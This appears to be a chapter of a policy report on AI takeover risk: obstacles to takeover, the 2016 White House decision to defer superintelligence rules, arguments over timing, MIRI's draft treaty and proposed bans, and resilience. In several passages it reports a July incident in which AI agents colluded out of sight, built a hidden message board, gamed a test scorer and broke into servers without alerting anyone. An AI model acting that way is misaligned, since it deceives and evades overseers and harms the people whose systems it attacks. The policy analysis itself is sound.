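The detailed story in AI 2027, including Consensus-1, the treaty and the dozen biological weapons, is still very unlikely to occur as written, and it was never meant as an exact prediction. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps gives good reason to doubt any particular plot, but much weaker reason to dismiss takeover in general.

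### Which obstacles only buy time

Slow shipping, chips that take three months to make, failed prototypes and a shortage of robots would delay a takeover, but a patient AI could outlast them all. Together, these obstacles make extinction by 2030 very unlikely, even if AI 2027 is right about AI research in 2027, because capable robot hands, complete supply chains and very fast doubling would all have to arrive in about three years. They have little bearing on whether extinction could happen by 2045.

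Other obstacles could prevent a takeover altogether. Crews who must load and launch weapons by hand, equipment with no network connection, and inspectors who don't rely on AI for their information would be as hard for an AI to overcome after ten years as after one. But people can remove these obstacles whenever they choose, whereas they can't simply choose to eliminate the time it takes to make a chip. They also have ordinary reasons to remove them. Automated weapons react faster, connected machines are cheaper to maintain, and AI inspectors don't need salaries. The claim that physical limits protect humanity is therefore strongest for the next few years. After that, it depends increasingly on whether people keep these obstacles in place.

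Delay also has some value, because the longer robots take to mature, the more time there is for warnings to arrive. Steckler expects the world to grow more alert while an AI prepares, whereas in *AI 2027* people become more trusting with every quiet week. The July intrusion is some evidence for Steckler's view, because the agents were capable of a serious attack but bad at hiding it, and the attack led OpenAI to pause training and a state government to investigate. If later systems pass through a similar stage, people will probably get more warnings before any AI can seize power.

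## The 2016 White House decision to leave superintelligence for later

Physical obstacles probably give governments at least a few years before AI could do without people. Governments can use that time to write rules for superintelligence, or wait until they know more about it. The United States chose to wait in October 2016, in the last months of Barack Obama's presidency.

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, set out this decision in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Its technology committee concluded that long-term concerns about a superintelligent "General AI" should have "little impact on current policy". General AI meant a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. The committee thought it prudent to pay some attention to harmful superintelligence, but said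 that such concerns "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". The report was advisory, though the president's science adviser and chief technology officer both signed its cover letter.

### What the council recommended instead

The council based its advice partly on a forecast that General AI was at least decades away. It called this the consensus of private-sector experts and agreed with it. The cover letter called human-level AI "very unlikely" in the next 20 years, a period that ends in October 2036.

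The council also thought that waiting would do little harm, because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It expected the government to build the capacity to handle worse risks later by dealing with existing security, privacy and safety problems and funding research on more distant ones.

None of the 23 recommendations would have restricted the development of advanced AI. The council asked agencies to track milestones in AI at home and abroad, and asked companies to tell the government when a milestone was close. It also wanted more long-term research, a mature field of AI safety engineering, closer attention to cybersecurity and a single policy on autonomous weapons. Its most detailed discussion of regulation concerned self-driving cars and drones. Those who answered its request for comments generally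 thought broad regulation of AI was inadvisable at the time.

The council recommended preparing while waiting, and some people who worried about superintelligence welcomed that. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* called the result "very promising". But Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to a passage that compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing, and suggested the evolution of the human brain as a better comparison.

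The forecast was less certain than the cover letter implied. The council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. It would be odd to give an event even odds by 2040 and call it very unlikely by 2036. The council had some reason to distrust early dates, since most of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 had put General AI about 20 years away. But it also noted that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than coin flips, and its own forecast looked 20 years ahead.

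### Would later rules be better informed?

The economist Robin Hanson makes a more general case for delay in his blog post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. He argues that people have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how they worked, and that we don't yet have that knowledge of AI that does tasks where losing control would matter. He adds that money invested now would pay for much more analysis later. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that spending on the problem early therefore needs a compelling justification.

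At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1 million set aside in 2016 would have grown to about $1.63 million by 2026. Researchers could then have spent it studying real AI agents, which they would have had to imagine in 2016.

The July intrusion supports Hanson's point about detail. Nobody in 2016 could have known that agents would build a message board inside a software service, or that impossible test questions would lead them to do it. But the general problem was already familiar, and the council quoted a list of safety problems from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and his colleagues. In one example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess covers up the mess or switches off its own vision. The agents that tried to fool OpenAI's scorer ten years later did something similar, so missing knowledge was only part of the difficulty.

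Some work also needs time that saved money can't replace later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that people see distant threats poorly, which favours doing targeted work late. But work that sets a field's direction, trains people or has to happen in sequence is more valuable early. Ten researchers can't do ten years of work in one year if each step depends on the last. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against writing a detailed rulebook now than against training inspectors or starting a research programme.

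### How gradual is gradual enough?

Hanson also expects people to have time to fix most problems as they appear. He thinks AI will probably develop like energy or transport, with many competing suppliers and abilities that grow slowly. If an AI that scheduled a taxi firm's cars stopped sending them to pick up passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that seized control of a company or an army would do more damage, but Hanson compares this to a coup, which people already know how to guard against. Rival companies and armies would limit the harm, and liability insurance would compensate bystanders.

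On this view, early work on controlling AI makes sense only if progress is unusually "lumpy", with one team's breakthrough suddenly producing an AI able to overpower everyone else. Hanson thinks this unlikely because small jumps in many narrow areas usually add up to smooth progress across a broad field. The council agreed that machine intelligence might keep growing gradually even after it passed human intelligence. The view still has informed support. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, and that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away.

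But even smooth progress can be too fast for governments to keep up with. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. If an AI ability doubled every year, it would grow about twentyfold in that time without any sudden jump.

Liability is also a weak safeguard against the largest harms. After an extinction, there would be nobody to compensate. Short of that, if a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, its victims can recover at most a tenth of that, so the company has too little reason to be careful.

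The July intrusion gives mixed evidence on whether AIs would check one another. The agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart worked together, and none of them alerted a person. This is some evidence against relying on one AI to restrain another, but the agents ran on just two models from the same company, so we can infer little from it about AIs that belong to competitors. The outcome fits Hanson's view in one respect, since Hugging Face noticed the attack and the damage was limited.

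### Does superintelligence distract from present harms?

A third argument for delay is that worrying about superintelligence takes attention away from present harms. Six days before the White House released its report, Baum (2016) quoted the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford describing superintelligence as at worst "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum replied that governments could work on both at once, for example by funding research on how to stop machines from causing harmful side effects.

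The charge became more common in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords has also said that fears for human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

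O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, explained how the distraction might work. In theory, governments could address both kinds of risk, but they have limited attention, money and political capital. He pointed to the voluntary commitments the White House had just negotiated with AI companies. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available and so largely ignored the products the companies were already selling.

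*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether warnings about extinction have the effects that critics attribute to them, such as increasing hype and investment in AI. ChatGPT may instead have caused the investment, which may then have caused the warnings.

The distraction argument also conflicts with the council's argument that nearly the same policies suit both kinds of danger. If the council is right, work on superintelligence takes little away from work on present harms. If the two compete for money and staff, the right policies must differ, and waiting is riskier than the council suggested. Someone could still hold both views by saying that the policies overlap and that superintelligence distracts only public debate from present harms.

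#### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

The best test of that possibility is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI might do.

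As expected, the headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. Their effect on views of present harms was less consistent.

| What participants rated about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
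|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Their likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Their likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Their impact if they occurred | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Their impact if they occurred | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The only clear change in the table is a small rise in concern. In the second experiment, perceived impact dropped, which fits the distraction argument, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, so a small distraction effect remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely. In every group, participants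 thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

These experiments can't show what happens to budgets or lawmakers. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but an agency that assigns 20 of its 50 specialists to superintelligence has 30 left for everything else, unless the new worry brings it more money. The participants had also read only five headlines, while a minister might spend years hearing from worried scientists and company lobbyists. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the results don't settle questions about institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

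The evidence on governments is limited and mixed. The voluntary commitments of 2023 fit the distraction argument, but President Biden's executive order on AI three months later does not, because it covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the risks from the most powerful models. Nobody knows what either would have contained without the warnings about extinction.

### The Collingridge dilemma

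David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a drawback of waiting for better information in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time people see the need to change a technology, change has become slow and expensive. His best-known sentence, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

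Croy (1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of leaded petrol. Decades later the harm was obvious, but by then other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

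Governments have often managed this dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that they let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and cleaned them up later. Civil aviation and nuclear power have done better still, because a fairly small number of competent organisations run them, build in several layers of protection and learn from small failures. The article adds that late control works only if no sudden or irreversible harm comes first. It also finds control hardest for technologies that are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined".

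AI fits that description in some ways but not others. Only a few companies can train the most powerful models, which makes training somewhat like nuclear power. But once a company releases an open model, anyone can copy it, which makes control much harder.

The internet's history offers lessons for both sides. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) warns that some early attempts to regulate online activity went too far. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes from internet governance that early choices have lasting effects and that the chance to make good rules may pass.

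Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for. He also thinks Collingridge exaggerated people's ignorance, since most technologies are neither completely unpredictable nor too established to change.

### When waiting is the better bet

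In a simple model, the choice between an early rule and a later one depends on three quantities. Suppose an early rule would avert a share *e* of the expected loss from superintelligence. A later, better-informed rule would avert a larger share *f*, but only if it came in time, which has probability *q*.

- Acting early averts *e* of the loss.
- Waiting averts *q* × *f* of the loss on average.

Costs aside, waiting is better only if *q* × *f* > *e*, or *q* > *e*/*f*. If an early rule would avert 30% of the loss and a later one 60%, the threshold is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 50%. Compared with the early rule's 30%, waiting averts 42% of the loss on average if the chance of being in time is 70%, but only 24% if the chance is 40%.

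The size of the loss doesn't affect this threshold. If costs are small, two people who agree about *e*, *f* and *q* should therefore agree about timing, even if one expects a moderate disaster and the other expects extinction.

To be in time, a government has to notice the danger and then act on it. Even if each step is fairly likely, say 80% for noticing and 60% for then acting, the chance of both is only 48%, just below the threshold. Obama mainly considered the first step in 2016. He told *Wired*, in remarks that MIRI quotes, that future generations would be "able to see it coming and figure it out". In June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board but let the test continue.

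Forecasts of AI give a rough idea of *q*. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. If a later rule took until 2034 and had to arrive before such AI, its chance of being in time would be about 50% on his numbers, which is the threshold. That may be too pessimistic, because AI that can do these jobs isn't necessarily superintelligent. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to predict the date precisely, so anyone who gives a precise value for *q* is probably overconfident.

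If the harm is gradual, a late rule still does some good, as pollution limits did for cars already on the road. Suppose a late rule averts 20% of the loss. The threshold then falls from 50% to 25%, since (0.3 − 0.2) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.25, so Hanson's belief in gradual progress supports waiting. After an extinction, a late rule would avert nothing, so the threshold would stay at 50%.

#### Adding costs

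Rules also slow useful products and favour large companies that can afford to comply. Suppose an early rule does harm equal to 10% of the expected loss. A later rule does harm equal to 5%, because it applies for less time, and none if it is never adopted. Waiting is then better if *q* exceeds (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ (0.6 − 0.05), or about 36%, so including these harms makes waiting more attractive.

Whether an early rule is worthwhile depends heavily on the probability of disaster. If disaster is a tenth as likely as people assumed, the same early rule costs as much as the entire expected loss and averts only 30% of it, so it is not worth having. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and MIRI is therefore about how likely disaster is, rather than about timing.

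#### Revising an early rule

The calculation so far assumes that an early rule is permanent. If a government can replace it once the better rule is available, acting early averts *f* when the replacement comes in time and *e* when it doesn't. With a 50% chance of being in time, acting early averts 45% of the loss on average, compared with 30% for waiting.

An early rule that can be revised is worth its 10% loss unless the chance that a later rule would come in time exceeds about 67%. Without the option to revise, that threshold is 36%. The difference supports Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct.

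This assumes that an early rule doesn't make a better one harder to pass. It might, if companies that have learned to comply with the early rule defend it, or if politicians consider the problem solved. Suppose a government starting from nothing would have an 80% chance of passing the better rule in time. If having an early rule cut that chance below 60%, waiting would be the better choice, even ignoring costs. But an early rule could also raise the chance, by giving a government inspectors and reports that help it notice danger.

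### What ten years of waiting gained and lost

By waiting, the United States almost certainly avoided a badly aimed law. In 2016 the council saw a "broad chasm" between human-level AI and existing systems, each of which handled a narrow task such as playing a game or recognising images. It asked researchers what would show that human-level AI was getting close, and they suggested three kinds of milestone: a robot that could do routine housecleaning as well as a person, a single method that could replace several specialised ones, and a system that could apply what it learned from one task to another, for example from translating Spanish to writing poetry in Russian.

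Language models passed the second and third milestones years ago, but the first remains far off, as Figure's trials in rented homes showed. A law set to take effect once a robot could clean a house would still not apply, even though AI agents have broken into a company's servers. Hanson was right about evidence, because regulators now have real evidence to work from, including the biology trials and the transcripts of the July attack.

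Control has become harder, as Collingridge would have predicted. In a 2016 submission that MIRI reproduces, the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, told the White House that private companies were already ahead in thinking about the risks. Its example was OpenAI, then a nonprofit with no need to make money for investors. OpenAI is now one of the businesses that a strict rule would restrict, and the government has become a major customer of the industry.

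AI development has also become harder for outsiders to follow. The council warned that competition might make AI companies more secretive and progress harder to monitor. The July attack came mostly from an unreleased model, and outsiders could study it only on OpenAI's terms.

The United States has made little lasting progress on rules for the most advanced AI. Biden's order required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary system for evaluating such models, and expressed doubt that Congress would pass a promising bill. The European Union and California, however, have passed binding laws.

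The council's claim that the same policies would suit either case has only partly held up. Better security and closer supervision would have helped against both ordinary hackers and OpenAI's agents. But limits on training a dangerous model, and inspections to check that other countries observe them, make sense mainly if superintelligence is a serious risk, and they take the longest to negotiate.

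On balance, the decision not to impose detailed restrictions in 2016 looks reasonable. If a detailed rule then would have averted 5% of the loss and a later one 60%, waiting was better as long as the later rule had more than about an 8% chance of arriving in time. The same reasoning gives less support to waiting now. Rules written in 2026 can draw on much better evidence, so *e* has probably risen, and a later rule would need a higher chance of arriving in time to justify waiting. There is also less time left to introduce one.

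The clearer mistake was to make the preparations voluntary. The council asked companies to keep the government informed about their progress but did not propose requiring it by law. In 2016 such a law would have affected only a handful of laboratories, and Congress could easily have repealed it if the danger had not materialized.

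## The proposed treaty to ban superintelligence and the case for resilience instead

A growing campaign wants governments to go much further than the council did in 2016 and prohibit superintelligence. Its best-known text, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, has more than 71,000 signatures. According to the Future of Life Institute, it calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. Its signatories include the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

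The statement doesn't explain how to enforce a ban. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued that governments could enforce one because so few companies make the necessary hardware. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia designs most of the chips. The data centres that train powerful AI use as much electricity as small cities, and satellites can see them. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, the members could respond with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence.

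Miotti gave no numerical threshold in that article. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would have banned any AI developed with more than an agreed amount of computing.

### What the draft treaty would prohibit

MIRI has published a much more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its fifteen articles set out a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs, and hardware by comparison with Nvidia's H100 chip.

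| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approved methods, and with inspectors' permission |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with exceptions for uses judged safe |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in a monitored facility |

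Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a small group with unmonitored chips would find it impractical to break the ban.

The upper threshold is far below the computing power companies already use to train models. By mid-2025 they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, but training another on that scale would require an exemption. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

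A limit on computing would not work for long by itself, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen chips could train it in a week. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. If the treaty's officials banned a line of research outright, nobody would be allowed to fund, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the limit effective.

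The treaty's proponents expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. Governments might lift it once researchers had a years-long record of solving AI alignment problems.

### Who would check, and how members would respond to cheating

Countries would have 120 days to declare their large chip clusters and move them into facilities that inspectors could visit. A new technical body would track chips from the factory onwards. Any training run between the two main thresholds would need prior written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The two countries' intelligence services would also look for secret projects, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

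A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, could then order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. If everything else failed, members could sabotage or bomb the facility. They would have to publish their reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but only by surrendering its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment.

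These arrangements are weakest between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The council needs consensus to approve a surprise inspection or find a violation, so either government could block action against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and on the threat of attacking a nuclear power. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the draft aims to avert military conflict by providing alternatives, but a strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war.

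Miotti compares the task to nuclear non-proliferation and points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the weapons have still spread. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. A ban on superintelligence would have to do better, because a single failure could defeat its purpose.

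### Can anyone define what to ban?

Jerry Kaplan, who also held that OpenAI's agents had no goals of their own in July, wrote his Persuasion article in reply to Miotti. He argued that no test separates superintelligence from today's AI, or research that leads towards it from research that doesn't. In his view, intelligence is a subjective judgment, more like beauty than a measurable quantity. He concluded that an effective ban would have to stop all related research and take the leading models off the market.

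Existing definitions give him some support. Two more appeared in September 2026, in bills before the British Parliament and the US Congress. ControlAI drafted the British bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the American bill, which *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarizes.

| Text | Superintelligence is AI that... |
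|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all mental tasks |
| MIRI's draft treaty | could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |
| British bill | could seriously damage national security by making the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police ineffective |
| American bill | matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity |

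The American definition is the most troublesome. AI that writes software and proves theorems arguably already matches people at a broad range of tasks, so a permanent ban might cover products that millions of people use. The definitions in MIRI's draft and the British bill are narrower, but officials could not safely test whether an AI met them, because an AI capable of destroying humanity might do so during a fully realistic test.

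MIRI's draft gets around this by treating any unauthorized training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to count chips and calculations, much as the police can enforce a speed limit without deciding which drivers are dangerous. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* would similarly regulate "precursor" resources that officials can measure by quantity, capacity or throughput.

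Kaplan is right that the definitions are poor, but a ban can work without a good definition if it limits computing instead. Such a limit would also stop harmless models and miss any dangerous model that needs little computing. Kaplan is also right that a ban would have to stop a great deal of research, although MIRI's draft would leave existing models in use.

His article is subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Governments have tried to stop weapons before they were widely used, and Scher and colleagues cite the international protocol against lasers designed to blind people. But inspectors can recognize such a laser much more easily than they could recognize a superintelligence.

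### What goes on inside a data centre

Kaplan also objected that a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show what its computers are doing. They might be mining bitcoin, streaming films or processing Amazon orders. This is a fair criticism of Miotti's article, which explains how to find data centres but not how to check what happens in them.

According to MIRI's draft, inspectors could generally tell an AI data centre from one that streams films, because AI chips have large, fast memory and circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. It would be harder to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one, which would remain legal. Training with 2025 methods required chips to exchange data much faster than running a model did, so inspectors could insist on slow connections between them. Inspectors could also measure power use and repeat some of the declared work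 to check that the operator had described it honestly. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Under the draft treaty, inspections would be less intrusive at sensitive sites such as military data centres. That would make governments more willing to sign, but a government would also be most likely to hide a secret project there.

Part of the draft is already out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote it when existing AI didn't clearly seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence, so they focused on training and left the use of finished models mostly unrestricted. They warned that once AI could automate a large part of AI development, governments would also have to control how people use existing models. They said this would be more invasive, and that it was unclear how difficult the monitoring would be. METR's estimate that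 AI accounts for most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress suggests that AI has reached that point or is near it.

### What a ban would cost

Kaplan argues that a ban would also sacrifice enormous benefits. AI that could design a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine against it. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, and he expects driverless vehicles to cut that toll by 80 to 90%.

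MIRI's draft makes an exception for Kaplan's best example. Its technical body could authorize training for driverless vehicles and medical technology even above the upper threshold, and research on specific uses such as drug discovery would remain unrestricted. Kaplan also reports that researchers across Stanford say AI is transforming their work, but he credits "the current early wave of AI systems", which they could keep using. The treaty would mean giving up better general-purpose AI, which Scher and colleagues accept is a real loss.

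We can use Kaplan's figures to estimate how large a loss would be worth accepting. Suppose a ban without exceptions delayed driverless vehicles by five years, and those vehicles would have prevented 85% of a million deaths each year.

- Lives lost through the delay: 5 × 850,000 = 4.25 million.
- As a share of 8 billion people: about 0.05%.

Among people alive today, such a ban would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.05 percentage points. If the risk is 0.12%, as the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 project estimated, a ban would have to remove more than two fifths of it to justify this one delay. If the risk is 20%, as the worried group estimated, removing less than a three-hundredth of it would be enough. A ban that also delayed cures for common diseases would need to reduce the risk by more.

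### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather prepare society for harm from AI than ban the technology. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world. A new ability has little economic effect until companies have built products around it, reorganized their work and dealt with regulation.

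The journalist Derek Thompson accepts this account of the economy but rejects Kapoor and Narayanan's view of safety. They answered him in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, agreeing that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse because an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company first. The July intrusion is another exception, since it came mostly from an unreleased model.

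Their 2025 essay argued that people can control AI in many ways besides giving it the right values. They can monitor it, audit it, install fail-safes and limit each system's access to what its task requires. The intrusion supports this point, because OpenAI had left out several such precautions.

Because experts disagree so much about where AI is heading, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to gather better evidence and favour policies that would help in many possible futures, mainly by building resilience. They would defend against cyberattacks by paying for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and by rewarding experts who report flaws. They would defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find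 gaps. Many of these measures would work whether or not an attacker had used AI.

They take encouragement from the history of computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Software companies responded with better browsers, operating systems and updates, and nobody had to restrict access to the internet. Programs that search for software flaws on a scale no person can match have been freely available for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers.

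The attacks of autumn 2026 fit this history fairly well, since Britain's NCSC said good practice could stop nearly all the ones it had seen. But the race to fix PHP shows how little time defenders may have. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they accept that restricting access to the most advanced AI might help in the short run.

### Why drastic measures might backfire

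Kapoor and Narayanan judge how "extraordinary" a government measure is by three criteria:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, rather than harm that has occurred, especially when a less restrictive alternative exists.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration.

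A measure need not meet all three, but the more it meets, the stronger the case for it has to be.

A ban on superintelligence clearly meets the first criterion. Whether it meets the second depends on which danger the ban is meant to prevent. A company whose model helps a stranger make a weapon is not directly responsible for the attack, but a company that loses control of its own agents is much closer to being directly responsible for the harm they do. The second criterion therefore counts more heavily against a ban meant to prevent misuse than against one meant to prevent loss of control.

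It would be normal lawmaking for legislatures to approve the treaty, but once they had, MIRI's draft would let two governments amend the rules for every other member. The draft would also let the head of the technical body tighten the limits for 30 days without anyone's approval.

Kapoor and Narayanan fear that restrictions would keep growing. Open models are at most months behind the best closed ones, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities away from the public would have to restrict open models too, and then online access to closed ones. It might even decide what researchers can publish. The next powerful technology could prompt demands for similar restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and later administrations reversed most of this, and encryption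 became the basis of online banking.

They also consider such a policy brittle. If governments relied on keeping AI scarce and neglected other defences, one discovery that made training much cheaper could leave everyone exposed at once.

The first argument is stronger against a country that acts alone than against a worldwide treaty. Scher and colleagues agree that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, but a worldwide limit would also slow the companies that are behind. Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. That is true of copying a finished model, but training a leading one still takes thousands of specialized chips.

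The argument about brittleness is harder to answer. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given ability about sevenfold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. MIRI's draft would restrict research to prevent another such advance, and this is the kind of growing control that Kapoor and Narayanan warn about. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is more authoritarian, because a superintelligence built under present conditions might be controlled by between one and ten people. That is a good reason to restrain AI companies, but it doesn't make monitoring thousands of researchers safe.

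### Harms that leave no second chance

Resilience depends on surviving each harm and learning from it. The companies that improved their software after the early internet worms still existed and had customers, money and time, but nobody would be left to improve anything after an extinction. Past successes are also biased evidence, because only a society that has survived its technologies can look back on its record.

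How much this matters depends on how often a society could not recover from an accident. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a society needs 20 serious AI accidents before it learns to prevent them.

- If 1 in 10,000 such accidents is unrecoverable: 0.9999²⁰ = a 99.8% chance of surviving all 20.
- If 1 in 100 is: 0.99²⁰ = an 82% chance.

Learning from accidents is an excellent policy in the first case and a reckless one in the second.

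Scher and colleagues add that defence may not be possible against every technology. Biological weapons might always favour the attacker. Even in computer security, where defenders might win in the end, AI could become able to attack critical systems before anyone had used it to protect them.

Kapoor and Narayanan have a good answer on misuse, since much of their programme would take effect before the first disaster. For example, companies can screen DNA orders before there is an epidemic. Smaller incidents may also come first, as the July intrusion did.

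That answer is weaker against a misaligned superintelligence, which could look for ways around each defence and might control the computers that do the screening. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such an AI is coming. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Resilience may be enough if they are right, and could still slow an AI down if they are wrong, but that AI would understand the defences better than the people running them. Much of the policy dispute is therefore about how capable AI will become.

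### After the July intrusion

The intrusion made supporters of a ban more insistent. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, they quoted messages between OpenAI's agents. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and would commit the United States to seeking international agreements. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

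Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that bills from individual British MPs very rarely become law and that the American bill conflicts with the policies of President Trump and the Republican majority in Congress.

On 23 September, the day Sanders formally unveiled the bill, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". World leaders were meeting at the United Nations at the time, and some called for restraint there. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, welcoming calls for pacing and coordination but saying that the situation required practical solutions.

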